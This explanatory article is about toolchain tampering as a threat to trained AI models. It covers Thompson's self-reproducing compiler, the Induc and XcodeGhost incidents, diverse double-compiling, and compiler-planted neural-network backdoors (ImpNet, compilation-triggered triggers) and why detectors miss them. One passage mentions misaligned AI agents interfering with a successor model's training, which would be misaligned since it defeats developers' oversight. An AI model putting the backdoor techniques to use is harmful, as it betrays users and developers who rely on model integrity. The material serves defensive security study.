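# Tampering with compilers, GPU kernels and firmware as a threat to the integrity of trained AI models

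## What runs between a model's weights and its answers?

A trained AI model consists of weights, which are numbers set during training and stored in a file, and an architecture, which is the arrangement of operations that uses them. To produce an answer, a computer carries out billions of multiplications and additions on the weights and the user's input. It does so through many layers of software and hardware: a framework, compilers, numerical libraries, drivers, firmware and memory. The toolchain is all the software that turns source code and weights into a running model, including the build systems that assemble it. Someone who altered one of these layers might change what a model learns or answers without touching its training data or architecture.

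Security engineers treat this as an integrity problem. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, define AI integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorized modifications that could compromise a system's outputs or behaviour. They apply it to the weights, the training data, and the infrastructure for training and inference (running the finished model). Model integrity, a slightly narrower idea, means that a model computes what its developers trained and tested, with nothing altered. It can fail without an attacker. Schneier, in *The Age of Integrity*, counts a system that cannot guarantee the accuracy of its data as an integrity breach even if nobody manipulated the data. A failing memory chip can produce the same wrong number as a saboteur, which makes sabotage harder to recognise.

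### One multiplication, from the framework to the memory

Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication. One layer of a language model multiplies a matrix of inputs X by a matrix of weights W to get Y = XW. Each entry of Y is a sum of products, Y_ij = X_i1·W_1j + X_i2·W_2j + … + X_iK·W_Kj, and in a large model K is in the thousands. In PyTorch, a widely used framework for building neural networks, a developer writes this multiplication as one line of Python. The line specifies the operation and the two matrices, but not the order in which the machine adds the products.

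PyTorch can execute that line with or without a compiler. Red Hat's *PyTorch Call Stack Deep Dive* (2026) traces the route without one, for a different operation. A dispatcher receives the Python call and selects code according to the device, the type of number and the layout of the data in memory. During training, a component called Autograd also records the information needed later to compute gradients, which determine how each weight should move. The call ends in a GPU kernel. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does many calculations in parallel, and Red Hat's *Why is PyTorch compile so fast* (2026) defines a kernel as "a function on the GPU". LLVM's *User Guide for NVPTX Back-end* distinguishes kernel functions, which the program on the main processor can call, from device functions, which only other GPU code can call.

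An operating-system kernel, unlike a GPU kernel, is the core of an operating system such as Linux or Windows and controls the whole machine. The GPU driver's "kernel modules" are parts of the operating-system kernel, not GPU kernels.

Running a separate kernel for each operation is slow, because every launch takes time and every intermediate result has to be written to memory and read back. A deep-learning compiler reduces both delays by turning a description of the whole model into fast machine code for particular hardware. PyTorch's *torch.compiler* (2023) describes how a component called TorchDynamo captures the Python program as a computation graph, a map of the operations and the data that flows between them. The default compiler, TorchInductor, then generates code from this graph. For NVIDIA, AMD and Intel GPUs, it relies on Triton, OpenAI's language and compiler for GPU kernels. According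 to PyTorch, TorchInductor groups dependent operations into single Triton kernels so that the data stays in fast memory close to the processor. It handles the training computation too, because PyTorch also captures the backward pass that computes the gradients.

Other deep-learning compilers are built in much the same way. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) divide them into a front end, which simplifies the graph without regard to the hardware, and a back end, which adapts the result to a particular chip and generates machine code. When they compiled a toy model that computes ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0, the compiler replaced the expression with 0.1x + 0.2. The two expressions are mathematically equal, but their results can differ slightly because computers round numbers during calculations.

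For a large matrix multiplication, the framework or compiler often calls a numerical library, a collection of ready-made mathematical routines. On NVIDIA hardware, that library is usually cuBLAS. According to NVIDIA's *cuBLAS* (2026), the calling program places the matrices in GPU memory, calls the function, and copies the result back. The library determines how the multiplication is done, and its choices don't appear in the developer's Python code. Some of its algorithms split the long sums in the multiplication into pieces, compute the pieces in parallel, and then add the partial sums. By default, it may also use Tensor Cores, special circuits for matrix multiplication, wherever it predicts they will be fastest.

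A GPU cannot run Triton or C++ code directly. NVIDIA's *The CUDA platform* describes two more translations. Compilers first produce PTX, an assembly language for an idealised NVIDIA GPU, and another tool then turns PTX into a cubin, the binary code for one generation of real chips. A program file can contain both forms. If it has no binary that fits the GPU, the driver compiles the PTX when the program runs and caches the result until the next driver upgrade. The machine code that multiplies the matrices may therefore not exist until the program starts, and a new driver can change it even if the model and the application stay the same.

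NVIDIA likens the driver to an operating system for the GPU. It loads the machine code and gives programs access to the chip. Part of the driver runs as ordinary program libraries, part inside the operating-system kernel, and part on the GPU as firmware, the built-in software that starts and manages a chip or board. NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware* explains that a small processor on the GPU, the GPU System Processor, takes over start-up and management tasks and runs firmware files that come with the driver. Every GPU generation since Turing (2018) uses this processor by default. The server also has its own firmware, which includes the BIOS, which starts the machine, and the firmware of the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer for remote management that could also give an intruder a way in.

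The lowest layer is GPU memory, which holds the weights, inputs and results during the calculation. The kernel multiplies whatever bits are stored there, so it processes a weight that somebody overwrote a second earlier in the same way as one that training produced.

### Who writes the layers, and who can read them

On a typical NVIDIA server the layers have these origins.

| Layer | Example | Written by | Source code |
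|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch | PyTorch's developers and outside contributors | Public |
| Deep-learning compiler | TorchInductor, Triton | PyTorch's developers, OpenAI, outside contributors | Public |
| Numerical library | cuBLAS | NVIDIA | Not public |
| Translator from PTX to machine code | ptxas | NVIDIA | Not public |
| Driver, program libraries | libcuda | NVIDIA | Not public |
| Driver, operating-system kernel modules | nvidia.ko | NVIDIA | Public in the open version |
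| GPU firmware | GSP firmware | NVIDIA | Not public |
| Server firmware | BIOS, BMC | Server and component makers | Mostly not public |

Much less source code is public below the compiler. NVIDIA publishes its operating-system kernel modules under open-source licences, and Blackwell and later GPUs work only with these open modules. The driver's program libraries are the same whether a user installs the open or the proprietary modules. *Open Source?* (cypherpunks2, 2025), a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, lists libcuda among the parts that remain closed.

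Some of the driver's work has also moved into closed firmware on the GPU. Hackaday's *NVIDIA releases drivers with openness flavor* (2022) pointed out that NVIDIA puts many functions in a binary file that runs on the GPU, while AMD and Intel implement them openly in the Linux kernel. NVIDIA's note to the Linux developers, reproduced in Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*, describes the driver as split between the main processor and the GPU System Processor.

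Outsiders have to reverse-engineer the closed parts to learn what they do. *PTXAS v13.0*, by grigoryevko, reverse-engineers the translator from PTX to machine code and recovers about 40,000 functions from a 38-megabyte file. Even the open kernel modules come already compiled in NVIDIA's installer, so users who accept them trust that the binary matches the published source. Advanced users can build the modules themselves.

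### Why the same calculation gives different numbers

Even with every layer intact, two machines can return slightly different values for the same multiplication because of rounding. Computers hold most of these values as floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation. The common 32-bit format, FP32, has 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. Because the fraction has a fixed length, the gaps between neighbouring values widen as the numbers grow. Between 2²⁶ (67,108,864) and 2²⁷ (134,217,728), the gap is 2²⁶ / 2²³ = 8. FP32 can represent 100,000,000 exactly, but the nearest other values it can represent are 99,999,992 and 100,000,008.

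Add 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1 in two different orders:

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 = 0

In the second line, the expression in brackets should equal −99,999,999. FP32 can't represent that number, so the machine rounds it to the nearest one it can, −100,000,000, and the 1 is lost.

An entry in a matrix product is a sum of thousands of terms, and different kernels group those terms differently. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) filled a 100 × 100 matrix with the value 0.01 and used a matrix product to sum the squares of its entries. The exact answer is 1. An NVIDIA A100 GPU returned 0.99999994 and an H100 returned 0.99999905, about sixteen times as far off, because the software selected a different kernel for each chip. A small difference like this, caused only by the order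 or precision of rounding, is called a numerical deviation.

The order of addition affects the result more in shorter number formats, because they round more coarsely. Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format with only 7 fraction bits. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) added 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in two different orders. The two sums were identical in FP32 but differed in BF16.

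Möller and colleagues conclude that a trained model is a family of very similar functions, one for each kind of hardware. Consistent with this, NVIDIA guarantees that its cuBLAS library is bitwise reproducible, meaning that it returns exactly the same bits on every run, but only for the same software version on GPUs with the same architecture and number of processor units. The guarantee does not hold when a program runs several streams of work on the GPU at once. These limits make it harder to catch tampering by repeating a calculation. Requiring identical bits would raise false alarms when untampered machines differ, but tolerating small differences leaves some room for tampering.

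### What tampering could change

An attacker might only want to make the model worse. Banerjee and Aarne call this sabotage and expect ordinary benchmarks to reveal it fairly easily. A backdoor is harder to find because it is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of a small square of white pixels that makes an image classifier output a label of the attacker's choice. NIST adds that the trigger has to be rare in normal use, or the odd behaviour would make users suspicious.

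Training is a procedure T that turns data D into weights W, written W = T(D). Inference is a function f that uses those weights to turn an input x into an answer y, written y = f(x, W). The toolchain and hardware carry out both T and f.

An attacker can replace the stored weights W after training, either in the file or in the copy in GPU memory, so that even an untampered f computes the wrong model. Banerjee and Aarne warn that an adversary could swap the whole file for a poisoned version, and recommend checksums and signatures as a defense. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) also covers attacks on the copy in memory after the file has passed its check.

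Tampering can instead change the computation at inference. An altered compiler, library or kernel replaces f with a different function but leaves the weights W unchanged, so a checksum of the weights would still match. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) built a compiler that plants a backdoor this way.

An altered layer can also change the computation during training, so that the same data produces different weights. The developers then test, sign and distribute those weights as their own. The effect would remain in the file even if the altered layer later disappeared from the machines.

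These effects can overlap. Training also runs f repeatedly, so one altered matrix-multiplication kernel could affect both the weights and the answers. Chen and colleagues prepared a model whose backdoor becomes active when an official compiler compiles it, without any tampering with the toolchain.

### Who could do it

A supplier has the widest reach, because people at NVIDIA, server makers and open-source projects write every layer. Clifford and colleagues describe three ways in which a malicious compiler could affect users. Users might download a model that somebody else has already compiled, or install a compiler as a binary without auditing it. An attacker might also contribute a new back end or optimisation to a respected compiler. The success of that attack would depend on whether the maintainers read every line or only test that the code works.

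An insider at the AI developer or its cloud provider already has access to the build systems and training machines through their job. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely attackers and nation-states, which can recruit insiders, as the most likely. They also list misaligned AI agents, because AI companies already use models to write code, and a model with that access could interfere with its successor's training.

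An intruder who remotely gains administrator rights could replace a library or a driver. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* also considers an attacker who modifies GPU firmware or the BIOS so that the machine misreports what software it has loaded.

Another customer on the same GPU or server has the least access, with no right to change anyone else's software. Hardware faults may still let that customer alter another's data. One such fault, listed in NIST's glossary, is Rowhammer, in which rapid access to one row of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows. The attacker only needs to run an ordinary program without special privileges on the same machine as the victim's model.

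It is still unclear how much concern these routes deserve. Banerjee and Aarne regard poisoned training data as the main danger. They exclude attacks that plant bugs in training infrastructure to slow AI development, though they call such attacks "quite plausible". They rank direct edits to the weights low because crude edits leave traces. Zeroed weights are easy to spot, and random noise makes the model's error jump above the level that developers logged at earlier checkpoints. That reasoning is sound for crude damage but not for a compiler or kernel that misbehaves only on a rare trigger, because the weights would show no edit and the error on ordinary test data need not change.

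## How can a compiler hide a change that its source code does not show?

An engineer who suspects that a compiler has been tampered with can read its source code, which is public for PyTorch and Triton. But before a computer can run C or C++ code, an earlier compiler must turn it into an executable, a file of machine code that can contain instructions the source lacks. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson explained how to keep such instructions in a compiler even when its users rebuild it from clean source code.

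### Thompson's three stages

Thompson begins with a puzzle from his college days, which was to write a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. A typical solution stores the program's text as data, with a placeholder where the data itself belongs, and prints the text with the placeholder filled in. Such a program can carry any amount of extra material, which it copies along with the rest. Another program can also generate the self-printing program.

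In the second stage, Thompson describes compilers that compile themselves. Developers write the C compiler in C, so they need an existing C compiler to build a new one. Suppose they want to add the symbol \v, which stands for the vertical tab character. The new compiler's source code can't use \v yet, because the old compiler would reject it. The developers therefore write the character's numeric code, 11, then build the compiler and install it. Now they can replace the 11 in the source with \v, and the installed compiler will accept it. The source code no longer contains the number, but the installed compiler does, and each compiler copies it into the next one it builds from that source.

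Thompson's last stage hides malicious code in the same way. He added lines to the C compiler that recognised the source code of the Unix login program and made the compiled program accept a password of his choice. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed those lines, so he added more that recognised the compiler's own source code and reinserted both additions, using the self-copying technique from the first stage. He compiled this version once, installed the result as the official compiler, and deleted both additions from the source. A user could then inspect every line of source for the compiler and the login program, rebuild both, and still get a login program that accepted the secret password. According to Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005), Thompson also altered the disassembler, which engineers use to read machine code, to hide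 the additions there too.

Thompson said he first read of the possibility in an Air Force document that he could no longer identify. Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, identify it as their own 1974 security review of the Multics operating system. The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell, the manufacturer, to deliver the Multics source code so that the customer could recompile it and remove any changes to the executables. The review pointed out that this precaution could fail, because a tampered compiler could insert a "trap door", the older term for a backdoor, into the operating system and preserve the trap door by recognising when it was compiling itself.

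Karger and Schell did not build that compiler, but they did plant a harmless trap door directly in the machine code on a Multics development system at MIT, to see whether quality checks would find it. Honeywell shipped it to the Pentagon. The trap door was discovered about a year after the review appeared, when it returned an odd error during a security audit of General Motors' Multics installation. Changing a single instruction would have made it actively malicious.

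### What the attack needs in order to survive

Almost forty years after the lecture, Russ Cox, who works on the Go programming language, asked Thompson for the code. *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (2023) describes the two files, which date from June 1975 and contain 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. Cox ran them on a simulated Unix system of the period. From the same clean source code, an unaltered compiler produced a 10,724-byte compiler and the altered one produced a 12,918-byte compiler. After installing the altered compiler, he rebuilt both the compiler and the login program from clean source and logged in as administrator with the hidden password. He also made a similar change to the modern Go compiler, and it persisted after he removed every trace of it from the source.

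These demonstrations prove that reading source code alone can't establish what an executable will do, but not that anyone has altered a particular compiler. Thompson's moral, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", goes further than his demonstration, because it holds only if users have no independent way to check an executable against its source.

The attack also depends on conditions that the lecture covers only briefly. Someone has to install the altered executable once, and users have to keep building new compilers with its descendants. The hidden code must also keep recognising its targets as other people edit them. Thompson's code looked for exact lines of text, so a programmer who rewrote one of those lines would have disabled part of it. Wheeler calls this weakness fragility. The next build is clean if the code fails to recognise the compiler, and the code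 may be discovered if it is triggered by the wrong program. Wheeler doubts that defenders can rely on this, because an attacker can include several ways of recognising the target, and programmers may mistake a malfunction for an ordinary compiler bug and work around it.

Thompson arranged for another group at Bell Labs to copy the altered compiler. According to Cox, the group noticed that the compiler grew each time it compiled itself. A mistake in Thompson's code caused this by adding an unnecessary byte to a piece of stored text. The group eventually broke the self-copying mechanism and ended up with a clean compiler. Accounts conflict on whether anyone understood what had been wrong. Wheeler writes that nobody ever detected the attack, and Thompson recalled in 2023 that the group broke it without finding out what it was.

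Much of PyTorch is written in C++, so an altered C++ compiler could change its compiled libraries while its public source stayed clean. Thompson's trick doesn't apply to PyTorch directly, because PyTorch is not a compiler that builds itself. *ML models must also think about trusting trust*, a Light Blue Touchpaper post by the ImpNet researchers, argues that the deep-learning compiler is another possible place for the change.

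### Induc and XcodeGhost

Attackers have infected programs through development tools using simpler methods than Thompson's. The Induc virus, which the Russian programmer Aleksandr Alekseev identified on 12 August 2009, targeted Delphi, a programming language and its development tools. According to Securelist's *A short history of Induc*, the virus checked whether a computer had one of four versions of Delphi. If so, it added its own code to the source of a standard library file, compiled that file, and deleted the altered source. Every program the developer then compiled contained the virus. When such a program reached another developer's computer, the virus could infect the copy of Delphi there.

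Induc did nothing except spread. It stole no data and opened no network connections, so antivirus software had no suspicious activity to detect. Securelist estimates that Induc circulated for about a year, although the earliest infected files Securelist cites date from November or December 2008, some nine months before the discovery. By the time it was discovered, Induc had reached popular programs such as the AIMP media player and the QIP messaging client. It had also infected several Brazilian programs for stealing bank details, whose developers had evidently compiled them with infected copies of Delphi.

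The usual safeguards against altered files worked badly here. Security companies had put infected programs on their lists of known clean software because the programs came from legitimate developers. QIP checked its own file against a checksum each time it started, but its developers had calculated the checksum after the infection, so the infected program passed the check and a disinfected copy failed it. A checksum or signature applied at the end of a build, including the build of a machine-learning library, can detect only changes made afterward.

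XcodeGhost appeared in September 2015 and reached far more people. Xcode is Apple's tool for building iPhone apps. Its installer was nearly 3 gigabytes, and downloads from Apple's servers were slow in China, so some developers took copies from a Chinese file-sharing service. Palo Alto Networks' *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode, Infects Apple iOS Apps* reports that somebody had tampered with every copy of versions 6.1 to 6.4 that the company's researchers downloaded from that service. The attacker had added a file of precompiled code where Xcode looks for standard system components, and Xcode built this code into its users' apps. The infected apps collected details such as the device's name, type and language and sent them to the attacker's servers.

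Apple's reviewers let at least two of the infected apps into the App Store before Palo Alto Networks published its analysis. The full count was more than 2,500 apps and 128 million customers, according to Apple emails that came out during its court case against Epic Games and are quoted in Vice's *The Fortnite Trial Is Exposing Details About the Biggest iPhone Hack*.

As in Thompson's attack, a developer affected by Induc or XcodeGhost could write harmless source code and compile it into a malicious program. Virus Bulletin's *Win32/Induc.C* (2011) even suggests that Thompson's lecture influenced Induc. But Induc altered a library and XcodeGhost added files to an installer, and neither made a compiler reinsert malicious code into new versions of itself. A developer could find either one by comparing the installed files with the originals, and could remove it from the tools by installing a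 clean copy. Checking the installer against Apple's signature was enough to reveal XcodeGhost's extra files. The developers who used the infected copies had either not run this check or ignored the result.

Attackers therefore have easier options than Thompson's self-copying compiler, including tampering with a build server. Cox argues that attackers who target software suppliers in general have little reason to build anything so elaborate, because hardly anyone checks whether a distributed program matches its public source code.

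### Diverse double-compiling

Diverse double-compiling checks for the self-copying compiler by using a second, independent compiler to test the suspect one. Henry Spencer proposed the idea in a short online post in 1998. David A. Wheeler named it, developed it in his 2005 paper, and formally proved it in his 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*.

Let c(s, X) be the executable that compiler X produces from source code s. Let A be the suspect compiler's executable and s_A its published source. A's developers say they built it with a parent compiler P, which has source s_P and is often an older version of the same program. The tester chooses an independent compiler T and proceeds as follows.

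1. Repeat the original build. If c(s_A, P) differs from A, the tester does not yet know all the settings and files that went into A, and has to find them first.
2. Compile the parent's source with the independent compiler. This gives a new parent, P′ = c(s_P, T).
3. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the new parent. This gives A′ = c(s_A, P′).
4. Compare A′ with A, bit by bit.

P and P′ will usually contain different machine code because different compilers produced them, and they may run on different kinds of processor. But they come from the same source code, so they should do the same thing. For example, two C compilers will turn a program that prints the result of 2 + 2 into different executables, but both executables should print 4. P and P′ are themselves compilers, and their output is another executable, so given the same source s_A and the same settings, they should produce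 identical files.

Hidden code in A or P can't affect A′, because neither A nor P runs during steps 2 and 3. If P inserted something into A that the source does not contain, A and A′ will differ. In Cox's reconstruction, a tester with a suitable second compiler would have obtained a 10,724-byte file to compare with the installed 12,918-byte file.

Often a compiler is its own parent, so that s_P = s_A. The whole test then reduces to checking whether

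c(s_A, c(s_A, T)) = A.

If the files match and Wheeler's assumptions hold, the executable corresponds to its source, so a reviewer can rely on the source code to describe the program people run. The reviewer still has to read it, because double-compiling reproduces any backdoor written into the source. *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* gives the example of Microsoft's Visual Studio, which was found in 2016 to add code for reporting usage data to the programs it compiled. The test could not typically detect that kind of behaviour. A mismatch does not prove tampering, since it can also come from a bug in T or an overlooked build setting.

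The test requires the source code of both the compiler and its parent. T must be able to compile the parent's source, which can take some work. Wheeler first demonstrated the test on the small compiler tcc, with the widely used compiler GCC as T. GCC initially failed to compile an old version of tcc because GCC's rules had become stricter since its earlier versions. The parent compiler must be deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. The tester also needs a computer and a comparison program that won't falsify the result.

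T can be slow, or even malicious, as long as it does nothing to affect this test. Wheeler answers critics who say the method only moves trust from one compiler to another by pointing out that an attacker would have to subvert both compilers in matching ways, and that the defender can choose T after the attack. A tester could use a compiler older than A, write a small one from scratch, or repeat the test with several. Wheeler's answer seems good as long as the compilers are independent, since two with a common ancestor might have inherited the same hidden code.

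Wheeler's dissertation applies the test to four compilers: a small C compiler, a small Lisp compiler, a deliberately corrupted version of the Lisp compiler, and GCC. The GCC result matters most for everyday software because it shows that the test can work on a large industrial compiler. Wheeler recommends repeating the test for every release, because passing once doesn't protect later ones. An attacker might put self-copying code into the source of one release and remove it from the next, so that the newest source looks clean but its executable still contains the code.

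### Repeatable builds and a tiny starting program

A simpler check is often enough for software other than compilers that compile themselves. If independent parties can build a program from the same source and get identical files, each can check the published copy against their own. Developers call such a build reproducible. Many builds store the current time, the user's name or the working directory in the finished file, which can make the copies differ. Cox had this problem with Thompson's code, when two altered compilers that should have matched differed in six bytes because each contained the name of its own source file.

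Reproducible builds can catch an intruder on one build server, because a rebuild elsewhere would produce a different file. They can't by themselves catch Thompson's attack, because everyone who uses the same altered compiler will get the same altered program. Double-compiling addresses this by using a second compiler. Developers can also build the compiler up from a starting point that people can inspect.

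The Go project's developers build each Go compiler with an earlier release, in a chain that goes back to Go 1.4, which they wrote in C. Anyone can repeat the sequence. The Go team also published programs for rebuilding its tools, and used them to verify a version that the Linux distribution Ubuntu supplies, without running Ubuntu. Go 1.4 still needs a C compiler, though, and that compiler needs a separate check.

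In 2023 the Guix project, which develops a system for building and distributing free software, announced in *The Full-Source Bootstrap* that its collection of more than 22,000 packages was now built starting from a single program of 357 bytes. The program turns text written as hexadecimal digits, a compact notation for bytes, into an executable. According to Guix's manual, the developers count it as source code because its bytes correspond directly to a human-readable, commented text file. The 357-byte program builds a slightly more capable program, which builds another, and after several such steps the process produces Mes, a small C compiler that can start the usual C-based build of the system.

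A careful reader can check 357 bytes by hand, which nobody can do for a modern compiler's executable. Bootstrapping from those bytes therefore removes the need to start with a large, unexplained compiler executable. People still have to review the source code of all the later steps and trust the existing processor and operating-system kernel that the chain runs on, either of which might interfere.

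### How far the AI toolchain has got

Distributions such as Guix and Debian prefer to package each component separately, which makes it easier to see where the code came from. PyTorch made this difficult because its source came bundled with code from 41 other projects, as *Courtès: What's in a package* (jake, 2021) reported on LWN in September 2021. The same month, the Guix developer Ludovic Courtès compared copies of PyTorch 1.9.0 from two of Guix's build servers and found that they differed (*python-pytorch is not reproducible*, Courtès, 2021).

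This has since improved for at least one version. Reproducible Builds' *pytorch*, a page of automatic test results for the Linux distribution Debian, lists PyTorch 2.6.0 as reproducible on ordinary 64-bit PC processors on 15 March 2025. Later versions can lose that status. Debian's changelog for PyTorch 2.12, from June 2026, records two new repairs. One puts a set of graphics files into a fixed order, because a varying order could change the result. The other removes a debugging option that made GCC write a random identifier each time it ran, so three of PyTorch's shared libraries differed in every build. Anyone checking those libraries for tampering would have found a mismatch even if nobody had altered them.

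Debian's default version is also not the one that matters most for large models. Debian's *README.Source* explains that the default package runs only on the main processor and that NVIDIA and AMD GPUs have separate variants. The NVIDIA variant has its own source package in "contrib", Debian's section for free software that depends on software outside its free collection. The 2025 result applies to the default package, not the NVIDIA one. Nix, another system for building software from exact recipes, has a similar division. A post on its forum, *RE: “What does CUDA team do (now)?”*, describes its packages for CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU computing platform, as "unfree".

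Comparable public results for Triton are hard to find. Even if the Triton package were fully reproducible, rebuilding it would check only the compiler that users downloaded, not the GPU kernels that the compiler generates on their machines after installation. Repeating the model's own calculations is a separate check with its own difficulties.

Outsiders can't rebuild NVIDIA's closed layers, from cuBLAS and the ptxas translator down to the GPU firmware, but users can compare checksums of the files they received. If an attacker had swapped the cuBLAS library on one company's servers, the company could notice that its copy differed from everyone else's. Comparing checksums wouldn't reveal a change made before NVIDIA released the library, because all the copies would match.

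The method can in principle be used even when source code is secret. Wheeler suggests that a trusted organisation, such as a government agency, could receive a supplier's private source code, run the test, and publish the checksums of the executables that passed. He also suggests extending the test from the compiler to all the software on a machine, including the code that starts it. For an AI server, NVIDIA and the makers of the other components would have to give the examiner their source code and enough detail about their build systems to reproduce the released files exactly. Customers would then rely on the examiner's review rather than on each supplier's word alone.

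Malicious changes are harder still to detect in hardware, as Thompson warned they would be at lower levels. Wheeler thinks that double-compiling could also apply to chips, but chip designers often lack the legal right to see the full design of components they license. Comparing finished chips is also much harder than comparing files, because the examiner has to inspect physical circuits. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated a sabotaged processor called A2, with an alteration that a single employee at a chip factory could plant. Swiss and American researchers have since developed an X-ray technique that might eventually let designers check a whole chip against its plans without destroying it.

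## Can a compiler plant a backdoor in a neural network?

Rebuilding a deep-learning compiler can show that its executable matches its source code, but not that the models it compiles will behave as their developers intended. Two research teams have shown how compilation can give a neural network a backdoor. In Clifford and colleagues' attack, the attacker controls the compiler but not the model. In Chen and colleagues' attack, the attacker supplies the model, which is then compiled with official, unmodified compilers. A company that builds its compiler from carefully reviewed source would be protected against the first attack but not the second.

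### An attacker who controls the compiler

Clifford and colleagues built their attack, ImpNet, into TVM, a widely used open-source deep-learning compiler. The altered TVM changes the model while it is still a computation graph, before any machine code exists. The compiled program contains the complete original network, but it also checks each input for a trigger and returns an answer the attacker chose if it finds one. In one demonstration, a text classifier flagged a violent passage as harmful, but reported no harmful content when the passage contained the trigger.

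Checks on the training data and the weights can't find this backdoor, because the compiler adds it after training and leaves the weights unchanged. Retraining the model doesn't help either, because the compiler adds the backdoor again when it compiles the retrained model.

A defender could instead run the compiled model on many inputs and hope that one of them contains the trigger. Clifford and colleagues measure the difficulty by the trigger's entropy, the number of yes-or-no guesses that someone who already knows the general type of trigger would have to get right. Their text trigger has just over 22 bits of entropy, or nearly 5 million possibilities, and does not occur anywhere in Wikipedia. Their image trigger has 300 bits, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possibilities. An ordinary test set will almost certainly contain neither. A determined defender who knew the type could probably find the text trigger,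 because five million inputs are not many for a computer, but nobody could find the image trigger by guessing.

Models infected by ImpNet gave the attacker's answer 100% of the time when the trigger was present, and their accuracy on ordinary inputs did not fall. BadNets, an early attack that poisons the training data, succeeded 92.7% of the time on average and reduced accuracy by 2.4%, although the comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and data. A compiler can achieve a 100% success rate because it can write the trigger condition directly into the program, whereas a poisoned model has to learn its backdoor from examples.

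The backdoor leaves traces in the compiled program. Clifford and colleagues examined an infected copy of BERT, a language model from Google, with Ghidra, a tool that turns machine code back into readable code. The infection had added about 600 lines to a function of 12,000 lines, in a program of several tens of thousands of lines. The names of three added functions hinted at their purpose, but 114 functions in the program had only generic names, so a defender can't count on such hints. The researchers consider detection infeasible in general, though possible for someone who already knows the attack. Their comparison suggests that a defender with a clean copy of TVM could find the backdoor more easily by compiling the same model again and looking at the differences, provided the compiler gives the same output each time.

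Other defences have drawbacks. Every input could be run twice, once with a little random noise, which might break the trigger and make the two answers disagree. This doubles the computation, and an attacker could design a trigger that survives noise. Reviewing the compiler's source helps only if the malicious code is in the public source. A person also has to read it line by line, because automated tools look for programming errors and this code has none.

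Clifford and colleagues advise users of safety-critical models to reject precompiled models and proprietary compilers that they can't verify. Few users of NVIDIA hardware could follow that advice completely, because the translator that produces the final machine code is closed-source. The researchers altered their own copy of TVM and did not test whether its maintainers would have accepted the changes.

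### An official compiler and a malicious model

In Chen and colleagues' scenario, the attacker publishes a model on a site such as Hugging Face, where developers share trained models. The victim downloads it, tests its accuracy, scans it for backdoors and finds nothing wrong, then compiles it with standard software. Only the compiled version responds to the trigger. The attack relies on the small numerical differences that compilers introduce when they rearrange a calculation.

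The researchers define three kinds of equivalence to describe what compilers preserve. Let M(x) be the scores that the original model gives to the possible labels for an input x, and let C(x) be the compiled model's scores. The original model's answer is the label with the highest score, written argmax M(x).

- **Semantic equivalence:** M(x) = C(x) for every possible input, so all the scores are identical.
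- **Decision equivalence:** argmax M(x) = argmax C(x) for every possible input. The scores may differ, but the answer never does.
- **Observable decision equivalence:** argmax M(x) = argmax C(x) for every input in a finite sample.

They measured how far real compilers meet these standards by compiling three image classifiers with PyTorch's compiler, TVM and Microsoft's ONNX Runtime, for an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU. In every setting, compilation changed some scores on 100 random test images but none of the labels. The largest deviation in each setting was between about 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹². The compilers therefore failed semantic equivalence but passed observable decision equivalence. Testing cannot confirm decision equivalence itself, because there are far too many possible images.

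Such deviations arise when the compiler fuses the two operations of the toy model ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0 into 0.1x + 0.2 by computing (0.3 − 0.1) / √1.0 in advance. With x = 1 and 64-bit numbers, the original order gives 0.30000000000000004, while the fused version gives 0.3.

The attacker trains a model so that such a difference decides its answer when the trigger is present. Chen and colleagues tried this on six image classifiers with the three compilers and two kinds of hardware, for 36 combinations. Before compilation, the trigger produced the attacker's label about as often as chance, roughly 10% of the time for models with ten labels and 1% for models with a hundred. The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 100% after compilation, but the detailed results show 100% in 20 of the 36 combinations and at least 96.6% in the rest. On clean images, the original and compiled models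 agreed at least 99.9% of the time.

Four backdoor detectors (Neural Cleanse, SCAn, MM-BD and STRIP) rated the uncompiled models much like clean ones. They did react to models with a conventional backdoor, so they were working. But the researchers ran them before compilation, when the trigger had no effect, so the results don't show what the detectors would report about the compiled program. Some detectors could not examine that program directly, because they need gradients and compilation removes the functions that calculate them.

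Testing one compiled version may not be enough either. The researchers prepared a model whose trigger worked 99.8% of the time when PyTorch's compiler built it for a GPU, but only at chance level in the other five settings. A user who compiled and tested it on a CPU would have seen nothing unusual. Fine-tuning, or training a model a little further, weakened the backdoor without removing it. In three models, the trigger's success rate fell from about 100% to 24%, 18% and 5%, compared with 10%, 10% and 1% for clean models.

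### Are "natural triggers" backdoors?

Chen and colleagues also searched for the effect in models that nobody had prepared for the attack. They took 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, including a Microsoft image classifier with over 220 million downloads, and compiled them with PyTorch's compiler for a GPU. They reported "natural triggers" in 31 of them.

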